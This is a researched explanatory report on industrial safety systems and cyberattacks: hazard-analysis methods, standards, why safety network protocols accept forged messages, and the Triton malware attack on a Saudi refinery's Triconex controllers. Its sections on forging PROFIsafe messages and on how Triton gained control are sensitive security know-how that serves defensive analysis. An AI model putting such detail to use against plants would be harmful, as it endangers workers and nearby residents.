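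For an attack, the percentage may be close to 100, since a flaw that lets an intruder into one controller also exists in an identical one. If the controllers come from two manufacturers, the attacker has to find two flaws. The guidelines to IEC 61511 list diverse technology among their security measures and note that it would typically need a different maintenance interface. But diversity requires more training and spare parts, and it loses much of its value if technicians manage both controllers from one computer.

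### Adding attackers to the hazard study

Plants already carry out process hazard analyses, in which a team asks what could go wrong and whether the safeguards would be adequate. Siemens Energy's *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis* (2024) notes that these analyses generally consider unintentional events. One solution is to include deliberate attacks in them.

In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, Cusimano and Gale (2018) warn that a SIL rating does not make a system immune to attack, and they explain how to assess the security of an SIS. They work for a consultancy that offers such assessments. In their method, called a cyber PHA, assessors visit the plant and record every connection to the SIS without disturbing its operation. They argue that a questionnaire alone is inadequate because it can miss undocumented connections.

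Staff from operations, engineering, IT and safety then meet in a workshop. They start with a serious accident from the existing hazard study, usually one that a control failure could start or that the SIS should prevent. Next they work out who could cause it deliberately, including contractors with extensive access, and through which weakness. They score the severity and likelihood, and recommend protection where the risk is too high.

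Starting from the accident keeps the work manageable, because there are far fewer ways for a plant to explode than there are flaws in its computers. *Risks of Cyber Attacks Against DI&C Systems* (2020), a University of Maryland study of digital control systems at nuclear plants, also starts from the effects of an attack. It applies its method to two historical attacks and a hypothetical one. Because the study focuses on plant safety, engineers can discuss its results openly.

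### Can anyone estimate the chance of an attack?

Cusimano and Gale recommend splitting the likelihood of a deliberate act into how often someone will try and how vulnerable the system is. They answer the common objection that nobody can calculate this likelihood by arguing that those who protect the Olympic Games have to assess such risks anyway.

This organises the question but doesn't supply the missing data. If experts put the yearly chance of an attempt between 1 and 10 percent, and the chance that it succeeds between 1 and 50 percent, the yearly chance of a successful attack lies between 0.0001 and 0.05. The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, and the 0.00044 from accidental causes falls inside it. Cusimano and Gale concede that no database records how often cyber events occur, and say their likelihoods are mainly for comparing scenarios.

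Past experience is a poor guide to the probability of a successful attack. No publicly known attack has caused a fatal accident by disabling a plant's safety system, which is consistent with a very low probability. But attackers learn from each other, and publishing a single flaw can expose every plant with the same controller on the same day, so the probability can jump in a way that a wear-out rate does not.

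The objection is therefore right about the precise figure, and adding a guessed attack rate to a SIL calculation would make the result look more reliable than it is. But a company can act without a precise figure. If it can't credibly argue that a successful attack is rarer than once in 2,300 years, it should not rely on the rated figure for accidents. Rough scores are also enough to decide which connection to remove first.

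### Keeping safety and security apart

Others prefer to leave the safety calculation as it is and give security to specialists. One practical reason is that a safety engineer wants a certified program to stay unchanged for years, whereas a security engineer may want to install a fix this week. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) offers guidance on coordinating the two fields, including the security environment around a safety system and trade-offs between safety and security. A summary of the report emphasises cooperation from the start of a design.

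Such trade-offs arise even in simple features. Locking a controller after five wrong passwords makes guessing harder, but it can also keep out a technician in an emergency.

Dividing the work between safety and security fails if each side assumes the other has done its part. A safety communication standard from the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards group, covers only functional safety. It requires a separate threat analysis of the finished installation, and its compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. A product can pass these tests and be installed in a plant where nobody did the threat analysis. In a set of cards about assumptions in this field, BSI (2025) includes a "perfect security boundary" and the belief that safety and security measures do not interact.

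In *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security*, Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) propose that safety and security teams keep their own standards but follow one combined schedule from design to maintenance. This makes either assessment harder to overlook, but it requires people who understand both fields.

### Safeguards that no computer controls

The most reliable defense against an unknown attacker is a device the attacker can't reach. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the force of the spring. It contains no software, so a forged message can't hold it shut.

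The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes a method, the security PHA review, for finding where such devices are needed. It recommends safeguards that are inherently immune to cyberattack in place of very demanding computer security. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, assessors look for scenarios in which the initiating event and all the barriers are "hackable". This check also appears in ISA's technical report on SIS security. Security is less critical where a relief valve or another mechanical device would still prevent the accident. Otherwise, the plant needs such a device or much stronger protection for its computers.

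In the pressure example, suppose the plant adds a relief valve that fails once in a hundred demands. An attacker who raises the pressure and disables the electronic shutdown now causes an accident in one case out of a hundred, so the added risk falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 a year. Multiplying the probabilities is valid again because the attacker cannot influence the valve, but it would not be if the attacker could wait until staff had isolated the valve for repair.

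In *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, Marszal claims that well-designed plants need no cybersecurity to prevent a catastrophic release. He heads an engineering consultancy and wrote a book on the method. His claim is plausible for hazards that a mechanical device can contain, but it partly depends on what counts as well designed. A relief valve may be too small for a runaway reaction, and opening it may release a toxic gas. Mechanical safeguards also don't prevent false stops, so an intruder may still be able to shut down the plant every day.

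Idaho National Laboratory promotes a related approach called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Engineers identify the outcomes an organisation could not survive, trace how an attacker could cause them, and change the physical process where possible. Such changes are easiest in a new plant. Adding a larger relief valve to an old plant may require a long shutdown and new pipework.

### What the standards require

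The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, requires designers to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" when they identify hazards. If they judge an attack reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends, but does not require, that they analyse the threat. A note also calls for them to consider whether activating a safety function unnecessarily could create a new hazard, which would cover some forged stops. The standard sets no requirements for the security measures themselves.

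IEC 61511 has been stricter since 2016, requiring a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system and a design that is resilient to the risks found. Access controls must restrict who can change the program or bypass a function. If staff force an input or output to a chosen value, the system must announce it or raise an alarm.

These clauses leave much to the plant's owner. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that they would not eliminate the weaknesses that a 2015 Chatham House report found at nuclear plants, such as unchanged factory passwords and phones charging from control-room computers. They also don't specify who should have access, even though a security guard who can watch a partner on patrol can't necessarily tell what that partner is typing. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reports that companies commonly treat the required assessment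 as an IT matter, and that their hazard studies rarely cover cyber weaknesses.

Both standards refer to IEC 62443, a series on protecting industrial control systems, for security details. It divides a plant's network into zones and sets a target security level for each, from level 1 for protection against casual or accidental misuse to level 4 for protection against skilled, well-funded attackers. A security level describes the strength of an opponent rather than a probability of failure, so nobody can convert it into a SIL. ISA calls the definitions "quite philosophical", but a separate part of the series translates them into technical requirements.

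The third edition of IEC 61508 will largely keep this division. A participant in its revision wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that the draft "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. The scope of the later draft keeps binding requirements on malicious action only in the hazard and risk analysis. The draft of Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures. The enquiry on the voting draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), closed in May 2025. Publication is planned for September 2026, but the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

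### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machinery sold in the EU to be protected against attack. Safety-critical software and data must be protected from corruption, and connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. An investigator could use these records to find out whether someone had altered the program behind an emergency stop, but a forged stop that changes no software may leave no trace in them.

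Manufacturers' associations asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposes postponing the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, so that companies do not have to prepare twice. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than a million euros for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access were already familiar and that companies that had done nothing since the rules were announced would not act if given more time.

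The manufacturers have a stronger case on the missing technical guidance. According to IBF Solutions, the supporting European standard, EN 50742, was still in its final vote in March 2026, which left manufacturers less than a year to apply it. But IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which covers changes up to 27 July 2026, lists no postponement. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before the January date.

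## Why do safety networks accept a well-made forgery?

Safety ratings and the factory networks that carry stop signals are both designed on the assumption that failures are accidental. Devices on these networks detect nearly every message that a fault has damaged, delayed or misdirected. But they act on a forged message if it is built correctly, because none of their checks depends on a secret.

### The black channel

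An emergency stop button used to have its own wires and relays, because regulations kept computers and networks out of safety functions. The extra wiring was expensive, and machines often stopped in awkward positions and took a long time to restart. In 1999 an industry association released PROFIsafe, which sends safety messages over the same cable as ordinary control data. PROFIBUS and PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) reports that companies had installed more than five million PROFIsafe devices.

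The ordinary network is not certified for safety, and certifying every cable, switch and radio link would be impractical. PROFIsafe's designers therefore treated the network as a "black channel". They assumed nothing about its speed or its own error checks and left all the checking to the safety devices at its ends. The same message can therefore travel over copper, optical fibre or a wireless link, even one that gets one bit in a hundred wrong. IEC 61784-3, the general standard for safety networks, uses the same approach (IEC, 2021).

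An earlier edition, IEC (2010), lists the errors that safety devices must handle: corruption, unintended repetition, wrong order, loss, excessive delay, insertion, masquerade and wrong addressing. "Masquerade" here means that a stray message happens to look like a genuine safety message, not that someone has attacked the system.

### How PROFIsafe checks a message

Suppose an emergency stop button beside a metal press reports to a safety controller many times a second. As long as the controller keeps receiving "not pressed", the press may run. PROFIsafe applies four checks to these messages.

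Each connection has an address unique within the network, so if a faulty network component delivers a message from another press's button, the address does not match. PROFIBUS and PROFINET International calls this an authenticity check, but the address only identifies the connection and isn't secret.

Each message also has a running number, which the sender and receiver calculate separately and include in the checksum instead of transmitting. If a network switch stores an old message and delivers it again, the controller rejects the copy because it is already using a later number. A single alternating bit would have been enough in principle, but the designers chose a 32-bit number because switches can hold messages back. A fixed rule generates the random-looking numbers from a starting value derived from the address.

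A watchdog timer, set in milliseconds, restarts whenever a valid message with a new number arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver brings the machine to its safe state. A 32-bit checksum detects corrupted data.

When a check fails, the controller replaces the received values with zeros, which normally cut the power. A person usually has to acknowledge the fault before the machine can run again.

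RT-RK's *Enabling Functional Safety Over Standard Industrial Networks* finds that two other widely used safety protocols, FSoE (Fail Safe over EtherCAT) and CIP Safety, use the black-channel principle, as PROFIsafe does. According to SEQRED's *EtherCAT*, FSoE has almost the same checks as PROFIsafe: a connection number, a sequence number, a checksum and a watchdog. CIP Safety uses time stamps to recognise old messages. None of the three protocols uses a secret key in its safety checks.

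### One in 4.3 billion, or every time

A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so if noise scrambles a message completely, the checksum will still match about once in 4.3 billion cases. If a badly shielded cable garbled one message an hour and staff restarted the press each time, the controller would accept a garbled message about once every 490,000 years on average.

This calculation depends on the machine stopping after each error. If it kept running while the cable garbled 100 messages a second, the controller would accept one of them about every 16 months.

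The residual error rate is the rate at which errors get past all the checks. In the example it is 1 ÷ 2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, per hour. A SIL 3 function on a machine may have up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. PROFIBUS and PROFINET International guarantees that PROFIsafe adds fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, which leaves 99 percent of the allowance for sensors, controllers and actuators. In a lecture for Siemens, Walter (2025) gives the same limit for communication.

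These figures don't apply to a forger. Someone who knows the address and the current number can calculate a matching checksum of any length, and the controller will accept the message every time. If the message carried a 32-bit message authentication code instead, a forger without the key would have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the code, and the first wrong guess would stop the machine.

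PROFIsafe's designers proved mathematically that the protocol works correctly even when more than two independent errors occur. A forger alters the data and then the checksum to match, so the two changes are not independent.

| Check | Accident it catches | Why a forger can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A message reaches the wrong device | The address is not secret |
| Running number | A message arrives twice, out of order or not at all | The numbers follow a rule that uses no secret key |
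| Watchdog | Messages arrive late or stop | The forger can send on time |
| Checksum | Noise changes the data | Anyone can calculate it |

### Which forgeries are dangerous

An attacker who can disturb messages on such a network can easily cause a false stop by garbling one message or delaying it until the watchdog runs out. A correctly forged "pressed" message also stops the press, but it is harder to investigate because staff see no communication fault and nobody admits to pressing the button.

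Suppressing a genuine stop is much harder. If an attacker blocks the button's message, the watchdog runs out and the machine stops anyway. A replayed "not pressed" message fails the number check.

To keep the press running, the attacker has to replace every message from the button with a valid "not pressed" message that is correctly numbered and arrives on time. The controller then receives no signal to stop the press, and nobody notices anything wrong until a worker presses the button. The attacker could also let the button's messages through and forge the controller's replies to the motor.

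*On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a radio network for sensors and actuators. It classes valid forged messages as a severe danger because they can falsify the readings of safety sensors, and it notes that safety analysis does not cover them. It rates jamming, flooding and replay as easier to carry out than forgery, but these attacks normally end in a safe state.

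### What researchers demonstrated

Åkerberg and Björkman (2009), in *Exploring Security in PROFINET IO*, attacked the ordinary network that carries PROFIsafe messages. Whether the devices shared a cable or were connected through switches, an attacker could control the data going to and from PROFINET devices, and therefore the connected machines, without either side detecting it.

They also attacked PROFIsafe itself and changed safety-related data without the protocol's checks detecting it. In *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, Åkerberg (2009) describes this as taking control of safety-critical devices. He adds that once an attacker gets past the firewalls, nothing else in process automation protects safety messages from sabotage.

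The attacker in this work already had access to the network, so it offers little evidence of how easily an outsider could gain that access. The work also concerned an older version of PROFIsafe. PROFIBUS and PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes the earlier design, in which both sides kept counters. The 2016 version instead uses number sequences that look random, which may make an attack more laborious but still involve no secret key.

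*On the Detection of Replay Attacks in Industrial Automation Networks*, a later study, again targets the underlying network, presenting two ways to take over a PROFINET device and replay recorded traffic to it. This is a serious problem for ordinary control data, but a recorded PROFIsafe message in that traffic should fail the number check and stop the machine. The attack would therefore cause a false stop rather than a missed one. The study also proposes a detection system that compares warnings from ordinary security software with alarms from the PROFINET devices, and reports testing it on a physical model.

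### The designers' reply

The designers never claimed that PROFIsafe would withstand attackers. PROFIBUS and PROFINET International requires every PROFIsafe network to be inside a "security zone", a closed network separated from everything else by firewalls and encrypted tunnels. The EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Specification* likewise leaves the network out of its safety considerations. IEC 61784-3 covers how safety relates to security separately from its error calculations, and leaves protection against attackers to other standards and other layers of the system.

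This division lets a company update its firewalls without having the safety protocol recertified. If outsiders really cannot reach the network, a secret key adds little protection and is one more thing that can fail.

Keeping the zone closed is difficult. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, notes that engineers could once change safety controls only at the machine. Companies have since connected these controls to computer networks, which makes dangerous remote interference possible. DGUV cites a 2014 attack on a German steel plant that prevented a controlled shutdown of a blast furnace and caused massive damage. The attack may not have involved a forged safety message, but it shows that attackers can reach equipment that has to be shut down safely.

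FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI maintain the main industrial protocols. Their *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, published in April 2026, acknowledges that most large plants don't keep their networks in strict layers, and that some Ethernet-based protocols reach as far as cloud services. It still relies on locked doors, supervision of visiting contractors, and users who always follow internal guidelines. That last assumption is optimistic, because the technology's own designers warn that frequent false stops tempt staff to remove safety functions.

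A firewall also doesn't stop attacks from a computer that is already behind it. *Additional security measures for PROFINET's proven IT security concept* notes that a successful attack on one PC within a zone bypasses the defences in front of it. The attackers at the second Polish heat and power plant entered through a private mobile network that its owner presumably also considered closed.

### What railways require

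EN 50159, the European railway standard for safety messages, makes the assumption about outsiders explicit by dividing networks into three categories. In Category 1, the designer knows all the equipment that can be connected, and the network's properties stay fixed. Category 2 allows for unknown equipment and changes, but the risk of unauthorised access must still be negligible. If the designer cannot exclude unauthorised access, the network belongs in Category 3, and its safety messages need cryptographic protection.

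For a closed network, the railway standard calls for much the same defences as PROFIsafe: numbered messages, time limits, identifiers and checksums. PROFIsafe's description credits IEC 62280-1, an international railway standard for closed networks, with helping prepare the way for safety communication. A companion standard, IEC 62280-2, covered open networks.

The railway rule is clearer than the factory standards about what to do when circumstances change. Suppose a factory connects a router to a closed safety network so that a supplier can diagnose faults from abroad. The factory standards require the plant to strengthen the zone around the network but allow the safety messages to stay as they are. The railway rule would require the designer to add cryptography to the messages unless there is a convincing case that no intruder can get through the router.

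This still depends on an honest classification. Taiwan's high-speed railway also believed that outsiders could not raise an alarm on its radio network. An engineer under pressure to avoid the cost of keys can overestimate a firewall and choose the wrong category. But the engineer has to write the assumption down, so an assessor can challenge it.

### Secured versions of the networks

Black-channel safety devices are designed without assumptions about the network, so engineers can fairly easily add authentication underneath without changing the certified safety program. Åkerberg proposed "security modules" of this kind in 2009. *On Safe and Secure Communication in Process Automation* (Åkerberg, 2011) extended the idea to plants that combine wired and wireless networks. He found that wired networks had mature safety functions but inadequate security, while wireless sensor networks had the reverse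 problem.

The industry has since developed its own versions. One is CIP Security, which protects EtherNet/IP, the Ethernet network that can carry CIP Safety. It lets devices prove their identity and protects messages in transit.

According to PROFIBUS and PROFINET International's *PROFINET Security*, PROFINET's security Class 1 mainly seals off and divides the network, and the changes it needed entered the specification in April 2020. Class 2 also protects the integrity and authenticity of process data. A PROFIsafe message needs this protection because a stop signal must be genuine, though it rarely has to be secret. Only the highest class adds encryption, because it takes a lot of computing time and many applications don't need it.

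OPC UA, a protocol for exchanging data between machines and software from different makers, also has a safety layer. In the OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer protocol*, the receiver checks a monitoring number and a checksum of the data. As in PROFIsafe, these checks use no secret, so protection against forgery has to come from OPC UA's own security functions, which can authenticate both ends of the underlying link. A plant that switches those functions off is no better protected than one using ordinary PROFIsafe.

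By April 2026, all the Ethernet-based protocols that FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI reviewed had security functions in their specifications. The older non-Ethernet networks had none. The review describes products and their adoption as still developing, and suggests that users without the new functions isolate an Ethernet network as they would an older one. It also allows plants to switch off some security functions so that older devices can take part, provided that other protection is sufficient. For many plants, the practical advice has therefore hardly changed since 2016, although PROFIBUS and PROFINET International's *PROFINET enhanced with further security measures* says that isolation alone is no longer enough.

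### Delay, keys and downtime

Whether the extra delay matters depends on the machine. PROFIsafe's description gives a rule for presses that stop when a hand breaks a beam of light. A hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, so the distance between the beam and the press must be at least that speed multiplied by the response time. For a response time of 50 milliseconds, the minimum distance is 10 centimetres. If authentication added 1 millisecond, the designer would have to move the beam 2 millimetres farther from the press.

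The same delay would last four cycles in a robot whose motors receive new instructions every quarter of a millisecond. *Protecting PROFINET cyclic real-time traffic* examines this kind of fast motion control, where the time for cryptography and the extra message length both matter. Delay is therefore a strong objection to cryptography for some machines, but a weak one for most emergency stop buttons.

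Keys are a more general problem. *Challenges and prospects of communication security* notes that industrial devices stay in service for decades, run without interruption and get little maintenance. Suppose a plant has 500 devices whose digital certificates last two years, so it renews 250 a year. If one renewal in a thousand fails and halts a production line, the plant has one extra false stop every four years. Most plants could tolerate that. But if technicians installed all 500 devices in the same week, the certificates would all expire together, and one missed renewal date could stop the whole plant.

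Like the stop caused by a rejected heartbeat, this one is safe, but a manager who has lost a day's production to it may order staff to switch off the authentication.

### EtherCAT's case for doing less

In *Built-in Cybersecurity*, Beckmann, Essler and colleagues (2026) argue that EtherCAT, the network underneath FSoE, needs no change to its protocol for nearly all common uses. They reject isolation as a general answer because workers can often reach the cables of a large machine. They also reject authentication in every device because it adds delay and requires certificates. In EtherCAT, only the main controller can create messages. The chips in the other devices discard foreign traffic and cannot alter data meant for another device. The controller can also detect an added device from tiny changes in the time a signal takes to travel round the network.

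SEQRED, a security company, is less confident. It says that EtherCAT in its basic form has neither authentication nor encryption, and that an attacker who reaches the cable or an unused port gains full control of the traffic. Beckmann and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the controller can disable unused ports, but they concede that not all controllers do so by default.

The paper's evidence is a certification by UL Solutions, a testing company, against more than 100 security requirements in three typical installations. Two of the paper's authors work for UL Solutions, and most of the others belong to the EtherCAT organisation or to Beckhoff, an automation company. The certificates cover IEC 62443's Security Level 2, which the paper describes as protection against targeted attacks by people without specialised expertise. To protect against skilled and well-resourced attackers,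 the paper recommends additional software in the main controller and the configuration tool.

The argument is reasonable for a device that someone plugs into the cable, but much weaker if an attacker takes over the main controller, which creates every message on the network. FSoE messages travel inside the ordinary data that this controller sends, and their checksum uses no secret. Beckmann and colleagues exclude the controller's other connections from their assessment, though they insist that users protect those connections carefully. The EtherCAT organisation is adding optional authenticated encryption that needs no certificates or new chips. This could keep a compromised controller from forging safety messages, but only if the keys are held in the safety devices and not in the controller.

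## What did the Triton malware do to a plant's safety controllers?

An intruder who can change a safety controller's program doesn't need to forge messages to it. In 2017, hackers gained this ability at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They planted hidden code in the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system (SIS), but in doing so they shut down part of the plant twice, and the second shutdown exposed them.

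The security company FireEye called the malware Triton, after its target, Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Dragos called it Trisis, and the US government called it HatMan. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes it as the first publicly known malware built to attack an SIS.

### From the office network to the safety system

The fullest account of the break-in comes from a US indictment that has not been tested in court. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the hackers entered the company's office network in May 2017, by a route not given in the indictment. They moved to a historian, a server that stores plant measurements, and studied its records of the Triconex controllers. From there, they used stolen credentials to reach an engineering workstation, a computer engineers use to change the controllers'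 programs. The workstation was part of the plant's ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers.

Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist, investigated the attack for Saudi Aramco, the oil company that owned over a third of Petro Rabigh. He said in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the plant's network was secure on paper. But the attackers got through a badly configured firewall between the office and plant networks, and they had also broken into the company's remote-access system.

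The intruders may have been in the plant's networks much longer than the indictment suggests. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, dates their arrival to 2014. If they arrived only in May 2017, they took about a month to get from the office network to a custom attack on one model of controller. That is possible only if they had prepared most of the malware elsewhere. But Gutmanis says investigators also found unrelated malware that had been at the plant for years, so some older traces could belong to other intruders.

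### June: a fault nobody could find

In June 2017, a Triconex safety controller shut down part of the plant, although nothing seemed to be wrong. According to the indictment, the hackers had installed an early version of Triton minutes earlier.

The plant treated the shutdown as an equipment failure. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that Gutmanis complained the inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not security. Production resumed after about a week, while the attackers were still in the network.

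Gutmanis and Schneider disagree about who missed the signs. Gutmanis says Schneider collected logs from the controller, studied them in its laboratory and blamed a mechanical fault. E&E News, an American energy news service, also reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant. Schneider told Dark Reading that it was not on site. It said the customer removed the controller's processors and sent them to California, and that disconnecting them from power erased their memory. The laboratory found no fault and returned them.

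The technical evidence supports Schneider on the erased memory, because a full reset removes Triton's changes to a controller. But the attackers had worked from a computer, and someone who examined the engineering workstation in June might have found their tools, as Gutmanis did two months later. The clean laboratory result was a reason to look further, since it left the shutdown unexplained.

### August: the malware comes to light

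The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, according to E&E News. Again, the control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August, but E&E News mentions a weekend shift, which fits 4 August better because it was a Friday, part of the Saudi weekend.

Later dates in other accounts refer to the discovery or its publication. Dragos found the malware in mid-November, and FireEye published its first analysis on 14 December. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* wrongly dates the attack itself to December.

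The June attack affected one controller. By August, six had been affected, according to Gutmanis, although early reports mentioned only one or two. Dark Reading reports that all six shut down, but E&E News says that two did. Some of the six protected the plant's burners and sulphur-removal equipment. If those protections failed when needed, the plant could explode or release hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas.

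This time the company suspected an attack. Schneider says one of its engineers responded within four hours. Gutmanis's team found suspicious traffic leaving the control network and remote sessions running from the office network to the engineering workstations. At first they could not rule out an insider. Then they found the attack tools on a workstation. Gutmanis believes the hackers left them there out of complacency.

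The hackers tried to hide the attack and keep their access. E&E News reports that they deleted Triton from the workstations in mid-August. When the company began requiring login codes sent by text message, they changed the phone numbers in its records so that the codes went to them. The company hired FireEye to remove the hackers.

The plant had meanwhile restarted. "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems," Gutmanis told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities.

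### What the malware gave its users

Triton consisted of a program for a Windows computer and code that this program loaded into the controller. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the US government's main technical report, explains how they worked together.

The Windows program imitated Schneider's engineering software, which communicates with the controllers over a protocol called TriStation. The protocol requires no authentication, so a controller accepted a new program from the attackers as it would from an engineer. Schneider had not published the protocol, but the attackers could have worked it out from a similar, published protocol and from recorded traffic. Crane makers had also relied on outsiders not knowing their message formats.

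Owners could restrict access to certain network addresses. This offered little protection, since the attackers were using a computer with an approved address.

An ordinary program loaded onto the controller cannot alter its firmware, so the attackers used a previously unknown flaw in one model to gain higher privileges and insert their own code into the running firmware. They also switched off a check that would have detected the change. The Windows program then overwrote the program it had loaded with one that did nothing.

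In early analyses, Dragos and Midnight Blue missed the flaw and wrote that Triton exploited no unknown vulnerability, but neither had all of the malware's files. CISA's later report, which Schneider helped prepare, corrected them.

The hidden code could read the controller's memory, change it and run code stored in it. It waited for specially prepared messages from any computer on the safety network and otherwise left the controller working as before. Triton therefore gave the attackers a way to disable protection later, for example by raising the pressure at which a valve should close, but did not disable any itself. CISA confirmed this access in tests by running its own code on a controller, using a version of the hidden code with its known bugs corrected.

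### The key left in "Program"

Each controller has a physical key switch with four positions: Run, Program, Stop and Remote. The controller normally rejects changes to its program when the switch is in Run, but accepts them when it is in Program. Schneider told customers never to leave a controller in Program, but some controllers at Petro Rabigh were left in that position.

According to the indictment, the hackers found that some controllers would accept new code only after someone turned the key, and both times they chose a controller whose key was already in Program. E&E News confirms that they could overwrite only controllers left in that position. The switch therefore worked where staff used it properly. Leaving the key in Program saves an engineer a trip to the cabinet before each change, and the plant's behaviour doesn't show that the protection is off.

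Turning the key to Run afterwards would not have locked the attackers out, because their code worked in every key position. The firmware uses the switch position to determine what to allow, and the attackers had changed the firmware. The switch does not physically prevent a program from writing to memory. Midnight Blue notes that even on an uninfected controller, a program can override Run and the engineering software can override Stop. A switch that cut the programming wires would be harder to bypass, but an engineer would then have to visit the controller for every change.

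Schneider also recommended showing operators an alarm whenever a key is in the Program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated this advice and added that staff should remove the key and lock it away. The alarm is inexpensive and alerts people who never open the cabinet to a forgotten key, but it works only if the controller reports the key's position accurately.

### Why the controllers stopped the plant

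A Triconex controller contains three main processors that run the same program independently. They compare their results and their copies of the program, and settle any difference by majority vote. If one processor differs from the other two, the controller corrects it or takes it out of service, and the plant keeps running.

As a simplified example, suppose each processor regularly calculates a number from its copy of the program, and the approved program gives 41.

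| Situation | Processor A | Processor B | Processor C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 41 | 41 | 41 | The plant runs |
| A random fault in one processor | 41 | 41 | 57 | A and B outvote C, and the plant runs |
| A malicious change that reaches the processors unevenly | 88 | 41 | 63 | No two agree, and the controller stops the plant |
| The same malicious change in all three | 88 | 88 | 88 | All agree, and the plant runs on the attacker's program |

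The August shutdown seems to have resembled the case in the third row. Midnight Blue says the controllers reportedly entered their safe state because a comparison between the three processors failed. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also says the SIS shut down safely because a check on its code failed. CISA's tests are consistent with these accounts, since at least one processor failed when the malware had to try more than once to load its program.

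Shutting down was the right response to a controller in an unknown condition, because a plant that handles hydrogen sulphide should not run on a safety system that may no longer work. The process was running normally, so both shutdowns were false stops by the usual definition. The company lost about a week of production each time, and the August shutdown led investigators to the malware.

The comparison between the three processors did not identify the cause of the June shutdown, so it could be mistaken for a hardware fault. The comparison also detected a problem only because the attackers made a mistake. Voting compares the processors with each other, not with an independent record of the program that engineers approved, so it would not detect a malicious change that reached all three.

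The attackers were also improving. According to the indictment, the first version of Triton stopped the plant within minutes, while the second ran for hours and spread to other controllers before one of them reacted. The indictment also alleges that several weeks later, one of the hackers returned to the office network and searched a file server to learn how the refinery had responded. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the first version of the government's report, warned that a working copy without the bugs might already exist.

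Comparing the controller's memory with an approved copy stored elsewhere could detect an identical change to all three processors. But it would need a trustworthy way to read the memory, because hidden code that controls the firmware could return the old contents.

### What did the attackers want?

Nobody recovered the final piece of code, which would have changed how the controllers behaved. Midnight Blue suggests the attackers may have wanted to test their access before adding it, or may not have written it yet. Roccia (2018), in *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems*, thinks they may have run out of time. The attackers could have had at least three different aims.

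The attackers may have wanted to shut the plant down. A shutdown is the only physical effect the malware is known to have had, and Dragos considered it the easiest one to achieve by attacking a safety instrumented system. To cause one, an attacker doesn't need to understand the plant's chemistry. Making operators doubt their safety system may be enough, because they are then likely to cut production while they investigate.

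Triton was a needlessly complicated way to cause a shutdown. Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant, pointed out in Dark Reading (2018) that an attacker can make a healthy safety system halt a plant by creating a condition that triggers it. The hackers already had access to the ordinary control system, which might have been enough to do this. If they only wanted a shutdown, they also had little reason to install hidden code that left the controllers running. Midnight Blue adds that they apparently tried several times to load particular instructions instead of just stopping the controllers.

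A second possibility is that the attackers wanted to be able to disable the protection later. Sources told E&E News that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and the design of the hidden code fits this well. Gutmanis has suggested that the plant may have been a testing ground for attacks elsewhere, which would also explain why they waited.

Disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an accident, so an attacker who wants one on a chosen day also has to make the process dangerous.

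That is the third possible aim, and the attackers' access to both systems is the best evidence for it. CISA considers it very likely that someone developed another component, or separate malware, to attack the control system at the same time. It also found a file in Triton with error-checking calculations for other industrial equipment, which Triton did not need. CISA says the file could, in the worst case, be evidence of this second component, but it has no proof. A programmer may instead have copied the file from another project without removing the unused parts.

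In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US Justice Department alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal, so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. SecurityWeek reported that Lee, at a conference in 2018, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people".

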